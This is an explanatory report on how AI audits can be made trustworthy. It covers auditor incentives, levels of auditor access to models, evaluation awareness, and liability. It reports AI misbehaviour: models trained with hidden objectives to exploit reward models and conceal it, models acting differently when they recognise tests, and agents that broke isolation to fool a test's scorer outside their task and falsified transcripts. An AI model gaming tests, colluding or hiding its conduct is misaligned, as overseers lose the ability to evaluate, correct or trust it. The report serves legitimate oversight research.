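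Miranda Bogen, one of the Center's researchers, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults but can't change what companies do without other measures to support them. She would add agreed ways to measure risk, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find. Under the White House accord, a failed check goes to a committee of the company's board, which decides what to do and doesn't have to tell anyone else.

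## When can an auditor's verdict be relied on?

A company's board can act on a failed check only if the auditor reports it. Under the White House accord, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, so the auditors have a reason to keep their clients happy. AI auditing is too new for anyone to know how much this matters, but the same arrangement is common in other industries. In one of them, economists changed the arrangement for some companies but not others and measured the effect.

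### Who pays the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that could pollute heavily had needed a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution on three visits a year and reported the readings to the state regulator. The regulator could fine or shut down factories that broke the limits.

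Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 for a typical textile factory, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. They did so despite rules against cheating that looked strict. Auditors needed degrees in science or engineering, and the regulator had to recertify them every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

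Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random. They made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
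- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also visited some of the factories still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these met the limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had reported 73% as just below the limit, where a factory looks compliant without attracting attention, but the engineers found only 19% in that range.

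Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut this to about 5%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and also reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting 0.21 standard deviations less than those under the old one, though a few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the gap. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories,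 so factories had reason to fear an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The old safeguards of qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence had not stopped auditors from making up results. A register of approved AI auditors, like the one California is setting up, relies on similar safeguards, so it will probably not be enough on its own.

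### Certificates that attract the wrong companies

Gujarat's factories had to undergo audits, but where certification is voluntary, a certificate can also mislead because of who applies for it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied privacy seals, which websites display to reassure visitors. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year and relied largely on the websites' assessments of their own practices.

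Edelman used SiteAdvisor's ratings of about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a unique email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 5.4% failed these tests, against 2.5% of the sites without it. One company with a seal made advertising software that could appear on people's computers without their consent and reinstalled itself after they removed it.

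Economists call the cause adverse selection. A shop that everyone already trusts gains little from a seal, while a site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses may gain a lot, because people would otherwise be suspicious of it. A strict certifier would reject that site, but if the certifier mostly takes applicants at their word, both can buy the seal for the same fee, and the dishonest site has more reason to do so.

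A seal should make a visitor more confident in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

Visitors didn't know this, and the seal's early members had given it a good name. None of the sites that TRUSTe had certified by 1998 later failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but by January 2006 the share of failures among its members had risen to 3.4%. TRUSTe had little incentive to reverse the trend, because it earned a fee for each site it certified and nothing for those it refused. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

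TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every site it certified had to make changes first. But a certifier that rejects 12% of applicants can still certify sites that are worse than average as a group, if enough bad sites apply. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's rules did not cover, such as sending hundreds of emails a week. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that visitors take a seal as a sign of generally good conduct. If so, some of the harm came from visitors misunderstanding what TRUSTe had promised to check.

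BBBOnLine, a stricter rival scheme run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. It examined applicants in detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample failed the tests. That is a lower rate than among uncertified sites, although the difference could be due to chance. However, the scheme was slow, with only 631 certificates issued, and it later closed to new applicants.

AI certificates could have the same problem, because a lender with a poor model may gain more from a certificate than a bank with a good reputation would. In that case, a certificate is informative only if the certifier rejects enough bad models to outweigh their makers' greater eagerness to apply.

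### New York's law on hiring software

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers to get a yearly independent audit of certain software they use to screen job applicants. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor mainly calculates "impact ratios". If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio, keep using the software and still comply.

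Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for the audits of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may still have complied with the law, which covers only software that employers rely on entirely, weigh more heavily than anything else, or use to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its software qualifies. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether there should have been one.

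Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously good. Several auditors said in interviews that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, whereas one that publishes nothing risks a fine of at most $1,500 a day, and only if somebody complains. Some employers may reasonably have concluded that it was safer to break the audit law by not publishing.

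Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later examined all 116 audits they could find (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). Just over half contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers do publish unflattering results. But many of the ratios were unreliable, mostly because employers did not know the race or sex of all their applicants. Suppose that in the example above, another 50 applicants had not stated their sex. The women's ratio would be 0.53 instead of 0.8 if all 50 were women the software rejected, and 1.2 if all were women it selected.

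Such gaps affected 83% of the audits. In audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case is unlikely, but the figure was still 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others. They also found audits based on randomly generated scores, which can't be used to learn how the software treats anyone. Other audits pooled data from several employers, so a company could publish an audit that included few or none of its own applicants.

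The city did little to correct this, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law firm, which advises employers, describes a review of the law's enforcement that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The responsible city department waited for complaints, but 75% of the test calls that state officials made to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the department. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state officials found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The city has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

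The state's review tested the regulator, much as the engineers' visits in Gujarat tested the auditors. For the law's first two years, an employer could post a poor audit, or none, with little risk that anyone would notice. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites the law and warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than people.

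### Auditors of frontier AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. Auditors of frontier AI may face even more pressure than Gujarat's did, because only a few companies build the most advanced AI. In Gujarat, hundreds of factories needed audits, so an auditor who lost one client could find another. But an evaluator who misses a serious danger in a famous model may suffer more publicly than an engineer who fabricates a reading for a textile mill.

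Auditors who work inside the company they audit also face social pressure not to criticise it. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed two sceptics about Dario Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to the Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

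Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, which makes some closeness to staff unavoidable. An auditor who never talks to them may not find out which of a million documents matter. The company could instead give her full access for a few months, and then someone who had never worked there would take over.

Amodei would let the evaluators publish their findings, but Anthropic could remove material that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security. He says it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards doubts that redactions would stay within these limits, and expects decisions about them to be political and commercial. Some secrecy is necessary, since nobody should publish instructions for defeating a safeguard that still protects the public. But a finding that the safeguard doesn't work is both sensitive and unfavourable,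 and under this proposal the company would decide whether to remove it.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. AI companies compete to hire the same people. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool further by excluding anyone who recently worked for a developer. Shapiro described this tradeoff for overseers in general.

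Finally, there is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier AI company. Gujarat's auditors had to compare a reading with a legal limit, such as 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of smoke. If they reported a false number, another engineer could show the error. If an auditor concludes that an AI company's safeguards are "adequate", a second auditor can disagree without proving that the first was careless or corrupt.

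### Making AI auditors harder to influence

The most direct remedy is to copy Gujarat's approach. A regulator or an industry body could collect a fee from every frontier developer, pay the auditors from the pool and assign them to companies. A company could then no longer reward a lenient auditor by rehiring her. Assignment could not be completely random, because an expert in cyberattacks may know little about biological weapons, but it could be random among the teams qualified for each job.

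Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform depended on one another. Without repeat checks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable even with the checks. Randomly assigned auditors would still have skimped on the work if the fee had not covered its cost. An AI auditing scheme that adopted only the cheapest of these measures might therefore achieve little.

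Repeat checks would work well for a lending model, because a second auditor could run the same 10,000 applications through the same network and should get the same approval rates. Repeat checks are harder to use when auditors search a general-purpose model for dangerous behaviour, because two competent, honest teams may find different faults. A bonus for agreeing with the second team could also discourage the first from trying anything unusual.

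One alternative is to test auditors with planted faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could have a developer hide a known flaw in a copy of its model and record how often auditors found it. This would measure how well auditors find that kind of flaw, though perhaps not how well they find one that nobody has imagined.

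An audit is also more reliable when it comes as a surprise. Gujarat's factories knew when the auditor was coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the day. AI models may do something similar. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and are more cautious when the user appears to work for an AI company. Chiodo wants auditors to sample what a model does when it has no indication that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that such samples would not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both samples from real use and tests designed to provoke problems.

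The remedy for suppressed findings is to take the decision about what to publish away from the company. An auditor could send her full report to a regulator, which would decide what to withhold from the public. Gerchick and colleagues similarly recommend requiring employers that use hiring software to submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would keep them all on one public website. Employers would also have to leave old audits online, because some had replaced the previous year's results with new ones at the same web address.

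Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties to a company before they start work, explain their methods, submit to independent quality reviews and be free to report unfavourable findings. These proposals are sensible, but they would still let companies choose and pay their auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. She also warns that if assessments cost too much, smaller developers will go without them. A central pool could help by charging small companies less.

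### What an outsider would need to know

Someone who reads that an AI system has passed an audit usually can't repeat the tests, but she can ask how the auditor reached the verdict and what would have happened if the system had failed the audit.

| A verdict carries more weight if... | To judge this, an outsider needs to know... |
|---|---|
| the company can't choose its auditor or withhold her pay | who appointed and paid the auditor, and what else she sells to the company |
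| the auditor used criteria that a bad system would fail | the criteria, what the audit left out, and how many applicants have failed |
| somebody independent repeats part of the work | how often the repeat checks gave a different result |
| the company can't hide an unfavourable report | which audits took place, what the published version omits, and who decided to omit it |
| a regulator acts on failures | what happened to companies that failed |

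The second column lists demands for disclosure by the auditor, the company or the regulator. None requires anyone to publish a model's weights or explain its outputs. Institutional oversight may therefore reduce the public's need to understand AI models, but it increases the need for information about the companies and the people who check them. Journalists and researchers could use this information on the public's behalf if it were easier to find than New York's audits were for the students.

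## How much of an AI system must an auditor be able to see?

The public can judge an audit by who paid for it and what it covered, without understanding the model. The auditor may need to understand the model, in which case oversight still depends on transparency, but only to her. No one needs to examine the model's internals if she can reach a sound verdict from its outputs.

### What each level of access allows

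*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor is allowed to examine. Most of its terms come from software testing, where a black box is a program that testers can run but whose code they cannot see.

| Access | What the auditor can examine | What she can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs, for any inputs she chooses | How the system behaves in the cases she tries |
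| Grey-box | Outputs and some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close the model came to giving a different answer |
| White-box | All the weights and internal activity, with the ability to retrain a copy | Which inputs make the model fail, what information it uses, and what further training could bring out |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, the company's own test results, and details of how people use the system | Where a fault came from, what the company knew and what it did about it |

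Outside-the-box access isn't a step above the others, since a company could hand over its documents and keep the model closed.

Black-box access was enough for the audit of the bank's lending network because the auditor only had to run 10,000 applications through it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access. The paper adds that black-box access provides evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access.

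Casper and colleagues accept that such tests are useful but think they miss too much. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so she has to guess which ones matter. Suppose an engineer has secretly trained the bank's network to approve anyone who asks for exactly £7,431, so that his friends can borrow money they won't repay. Hardly any of the auditor's 10,000 applications will ask for that sum, and one surprising approval wouldn't attract her attention. If she had the training data, she might notice 300 approved applications for the same odd amount. If she had the weights, she could calculate how much each detail of an application raises or lowers the score, and use this to have a computer search for inputs that make the network fail. This search is much faster than guessing, though it might still miss such a narrow trigger.

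Outputs also don't show which part of a system produced them. A chatbot may refuse to help with a cyberattack because the developer trained the model to refuse, or because a separate filter blocked the request. The difference matters if someone steals the model, because the thief can run it without the filter. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small amount of further training almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. A model that refuses all dangerous requests in a black-box test can therefore still be capable of answering them, and an auditor could discover this by retraining a copy.

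Documents help the auditor decide where to look. If she knows what the company has already tested, she can test something else, and if she knows how it collected its data, she can look for the biases those methods would produce. Researchers who examined some widely used training datasets found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked.

Companies worry that deeper access would leak their models and trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work at the company's offices, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites, or run their analyses on the company's computers without being able to copy the weights. Auditors could also sign confidentiality agreements, as the company's staff already do. The researchers suspect that companies refuse deeper access partly because a thorough audit could expose poor performance or careless management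 and lead to lawsuits.

As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the most advanced models had worked with black-box access and at most a summary document from the developer. Access has since improved, but unevenly. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They could read the full written reasoning of three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5.

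### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested how much access matters. They trained a language model to pursue a goal that its users wouldn't want, then asked four teams of researchers to work out what the goal was.

The goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers gave the model invented documents about dozens of these flaws, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit the flaws, even when this made its answers worse, and to conceal that it was doing so.

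The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. The successful teams searched the training data and tried to provoke the model into revealing the goal. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into a large number of patterns, many of which a person can name.

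This is good evidence that access helps, but it comes from only four teams. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. The data was also unusually revealing, because it included documents that described the flaws outright.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which the auditor was an AI agent with no access to training data. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

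| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a second AI that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and adjustments to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The most successful tool didn't use the model's internals. Tools that did use them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models but made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations.

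These results seem to contradict Casper and colleagues, but the auditor was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes neglected a tool, failed to separate useful evidence from noise, or had the right evidence but drew no conclusion from it. A skilled person might have made better use of the same access. The experiment does show that access to a model helps little unless the auditor can interpret the evidence it provides.

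The 58% figure may also overstate how well the best tool would work in practice. The tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on descriptions of their behaviour. It helped much less with models trained on examples, and hardly at all with those trained hardest not to confess. Faults in real models probably come from examples and rewards more often than from descriptions, so the lower success rates may be more realistic.

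The agent also found different faults with different tools. Using chat alone, it identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. With the summaries from the testing program, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 attempts and the deference in 41. An auditor who used only the tool with the better average would have missed many cases that the agent caught with the other.

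In December 2025, AISI published a similar game that compared ten methods of detecting models that deliberately do badly on tests. The auditors in the game could not reliably tell these models from honest ones.

### Models that recognise a test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* claims another advantage for black-box audits: their results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is reasonable for a lending network, which calculates scores the same way whether or not it is being audited. It is much less safe to assume for recent language models, which can recognize that they are probably being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and may behave differently as a result.

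According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model that recognises a test could hide its abilities by underperforming, or appear safer and more cooperative than it is. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that, in a study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations. OpenAI says this awareness has already affected the results of behavioural tests.

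Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the cases it classifies as real use, but in only 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. It recognises 95% of tests and mistakes 5% of real uses for tests. The auditor will then measure a misbehaviour rate of about 0.2% (0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%), while the public experiences a rate of about 1.9%. Running ten times as many tests would only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. The 3/*n* bound on the failure rate after *n* clean tests fails for the same reason.

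The auditor's identity can also affect her results. *User awareness in frontier models*, a Transluce study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, notes that some coding assistants put the user's email address where the model can read it, and that models can recognise some authors from their writing style. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher or to work for certain AI organisations, models could express less confidence about their own behaviour, be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, and reason more often.

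These effects were small on average and varied between models, and could bias an audit in either direction. A famous auditor might find a model more cautious than a stranger would, or more willing to help with something harmful. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce told Krywko that older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do so visibly. An auditor who reads only what the model writes may therefore not know that it has adapted to her.

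In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A Chinese news report on its findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), states that in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

A model may consider that it is being tested without being convinced of it or behaving differently because of it. If the model wondered about this just as often in real use, its behaviour in tests might still be a fair guide. But an auditor can't assume so, and at this rate she has little to compare, because only 40 of 1,000 episodes would show how the model behaves when it hasn't raised the question. Those 40 may also be unusual in other ways.

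Access to a model's internals offers one way to check whether it behaves better because it recognises a test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic safety report in which researchers suppressed an internal pattern linked to recognising tests. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, though still less often than an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing random patterns had a much smaller effect, so the change probably didn't come just from tampering with the model. An auditor who saw only outputs could not have run this check, and would have recorded the lower rate of misbehaviour as the model's true rate.

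### What an attack's records revealed

Tests show what a model does under conditions an auditor has thought of, but records of what it has already done can show her things she would never have thought to test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, in OpenAI's first account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company's agents had been trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test.

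METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that recorded individual agents' actions and their unedited written reasoning. They found that:

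- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- The agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers.
- Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible, which the test's makers had not intended.
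- Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

Nobody could have learned this from the agents' test scores, and it affects what OpenAI should do next. Removing the impossible tasks might have weakened the main motive for the attack, while guarding the answers more closely would have left it in place.

The investigation also supports Maurice Chiodo's view that auditors need staff more than documents. METR's three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They first thought "PHASEONE", a recurring term in the messages, was a stage of the agents' project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. OpenAI's staff answered their questions and assembled more complete records after the team pointed out gaps.

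OpenAI controlled much of what the investigators could see and publish. It set the dates under investigation, which left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and METR did not assess OpenAI's plans for preventing another attack. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could say whether the cuts mattered. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000. It acknowledges that some of its editorial decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, though it stands by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of access would not have had this worry.

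Even complete records may be inaccurate. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. An auditor therefore needs at least some records that the system under investigation can't alter. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

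### Can looking inside show that nothing is wrong?

Casper and colleagues hope that white-box access will eventually let auditors do more than find faults. A limited number of tests can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals whatever they want to hear. Even if she compares its answers in thousands of conversations and finds no difference, it may still pander in others. She would have much stronger evidence if she could establish that nothing in its internal activity differs according to the user's politics, because the chatbot would then have no information to base the pandering on.

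Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that interpretability may find a problem but can't show that none exists. He doubts it will ever be reliable enough to rule out the danger that most concerns him, an advanced model that deceives people.

Ruling out deception is harder than finding it, because one example is enough to show that a model deceives, but ruling it out requires accounting for everything in the model that might matter. Current tools leave gaps. A sparse autoencoder reproduces a model's internal activity only approximately, and whatever it leaves out could be important. Researchers also can't easily measure how much they are missing. If the tool labels a pattern "the user is conservative", they have no reference for checking whether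 the label is correct or whether the same information is also stored elsewhere. A highly capable model might also reason in ways that the tools weren't built to detect, or learn to hide its reasoning from them.

If the chatbot's auditor finds no trace of the user's politics, she can't tell whether the chatbot doesn't store them or stores them in a form that her tool can't read. Casper and colleagues concede that the methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly. They and Nanda differ mostly over how much to expect from better tools.

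The experiments so far support Nanda's view. In *AuditBench*, every tool often missed behaviours that the researchers had planted and could describe in a sentence. A deceptive goal that arose by accident might be harder to recognise, because there would be no known answer to check guesses against.

Nanda's argument does not justify returning to testing outputs alone. He thinks black-box methods are unreliable too, because a deceptive model could behave well whenever it suspected a test. He would use interpretability as one safeguard among several, for instance to investigate strange behaviour that testers have noticed or to find out whether a model recognises their tests. Another safeguard is the model's written reasoning, though it may not reflect what produced its answer.

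### What combined evidence can support

If no method can rule out a hidden fault, several together can still make one less likely. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Her method finds such objectives 60% of the time, slightly better than the best tool in *AuditBench*, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model has one falls to

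(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4%.

If she adds an equally good second method whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, and it also finds nothing, the chance falls to just under 2%. A third such method that also finds nothing would bring it below 1%. But if the added methods miss the same models as the first, the chance stays at 4% however many she adds.

An auditor should therefore choose methods that fail for different reasons. A model that recognises tests can mislead her in all of them, but she could still find something odd in its training data. The company might withhold part of that data, but she could still sample what the model does in real use. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour.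 These checks would reassure the public more if an outsider could see all the results.

The 60% in this calculation would have to come from trials with planted faults, so it may not hold for other kinds of fault.

Some of the methods may also become less effective at the same time. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which AISI published in May 2026, drew on interviews with 25 experts. AISI says in a summary that much current oversight depends on conditions that are likely to weaken unless someone intervenes. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If models stopped writing out informative reasoning, for example, monitors would catch less misconduct and investigations like METR's would become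 much harder.

Thorough auditing is also expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers who test frontier models are struggling with the cost of computing and the speed of development. During its six days on site, METR used $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI gave it, and few auditors could pay that much themselves. A right to computing power may therefore be as important to an auditor as a right to see the weights.

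Even an auditor with every kind of access would not have full model transparency, because even the company that built a large model doesn't have it. Oversight can give her the company's evidence and the means to gather her own, but not an understanding that nobody has. This is a problem for anyone who expects the overseer to understand the model on the public's behalf, as Knowles and Richards do on the strict reading. It fits better with Herrera and Calderón's view that an overseer can supervise a model she doesn't fully understand, as long as she can see far more than its outputs.

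How much an auditor needs to see depends on the system. For a bank's lending model, she could learn most of what matters from its outputs, its training data and a few conversations with the engineers. She could then report approval rates for each group and how much an applicant's address affects them. For a frontier model, she would also need access to internals, incident records and staff. If she found no faults, she could honestly report only that result, which methods she had used, how often each had found planted faults, and what the company had kept from her.

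## Can liability and sanctions hold anyone to account for what an AI system does?

An auditor's report protects the public only if somebody has a reason to act on it. A surgeon who ignores a damning review can lose his licence, income and reputation. A model has none of these, so the comparison with human professionals seems to fail here.

### A system with nothing to lose

In 2026, one essayist drew a general hypothesis from this difference, proposing that people can trust one another without seeing into each other's minds because groups detect bad behaviour and push back against it, mostly without planning to. Guilt and the fear of exclusion restrain the wrongdoer, while other people get angry, gossip and remember. The essayist cites psychologists' finding that one betrayal can outweigh a long record of honesty, whereas a single mistake does little harm to a reputation for skill.

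The main evidence about punishment is an experiment the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002. Strangers in groups of four could keep their money or put it into a shared pot, and every unit in the pot paid 0.4 units to each member. Contributing one unit therefore earned the group 1.6 units but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. When players could pay to fine those who contributed little, many did, even though they would never meet those players again. Contributions rose when fines were allowed and dwindled when they were not.

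The essayist argues that an AI system isn't subject to this mechanism. It feels no guilt, and training it on written rules doesn't help much, because nobody wrote most of the mechanism down. This is one author's conjecture, and no experiment has tested it on AI. The essayist also concedes that people trust bridges and calculators, which have nothing to lose either.

The usual reply is that sanctions should fall on the companies that build and deploy AI. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways after a series of traffic violations. Waymo then took its cars off highways in its other markets too. Although the cars cannot feel shame, people noticed the bad driving, and a sanction on the company changed the behaviour of a whole fleet at once.

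A sanction on a company still works differently from a sanction on a surgeon. Fear of disgrace can make a surgeon more careful in the middle of an operation, but the threat of a penalty against a company can affect a model only through what the company's staff do, such as training it, testing it and watching it in use. The threat can make staff try harder, but it can't give them knowledge that nobody has. If they don't know how to make a model safe, the most useful thing a penalty can do is deter them from running it.

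### When a penalty deters

Economists have usually analysed deterrence as a comparison, following a theory that Gary Becker set out in 1968. A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer can save $10 million by leaving out monitoring that the law requires. If it has a 5% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $200 million ($10 million ÷ 0.05) for the expected penalty to outweigh the savings. That 5% could reflect a 25% chance that someone notices the missing monitoring and a 20% chance that they can then prove it.

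Taking away the profit is therefore not enough. If the only penalty is handing back a $10 million profit, and that happens one time in 20, a developer expects to lose $500,000. New York's law on hiring software had a similar weakness, since the fines were small and the city hardly looked for violations.

A government can raise the penalty or the chance of detection. If the chance rises to 50%, any penalty above $20 million is enough. Raising the chance of detection is often better, because a company with $50 million can't pay a fine of $200 million, and harsh penalties give staff a reason to hide what went wrong. American aviation regulators generally waive the penalty for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential programme run by NASA. They give up some fines to learn about dangers they would otherwise miss.

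Audits also help by making detection more likely. But the formula describes a company that chooses to break a rule. Many of the harms AI causes will be accidental, and then courts have to decide who pays for them.

### Negligence, strict liability and insurance

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to calculate chemotherapy doses, and the network sets one patient's dose far too high. Under the law of *negligence*, she has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. If an extra test costs $1 million and would cut the chance of a $50 million accident by five percentage points, it prevents $2.5 million of harm on average, so a developer that skips it is careless.

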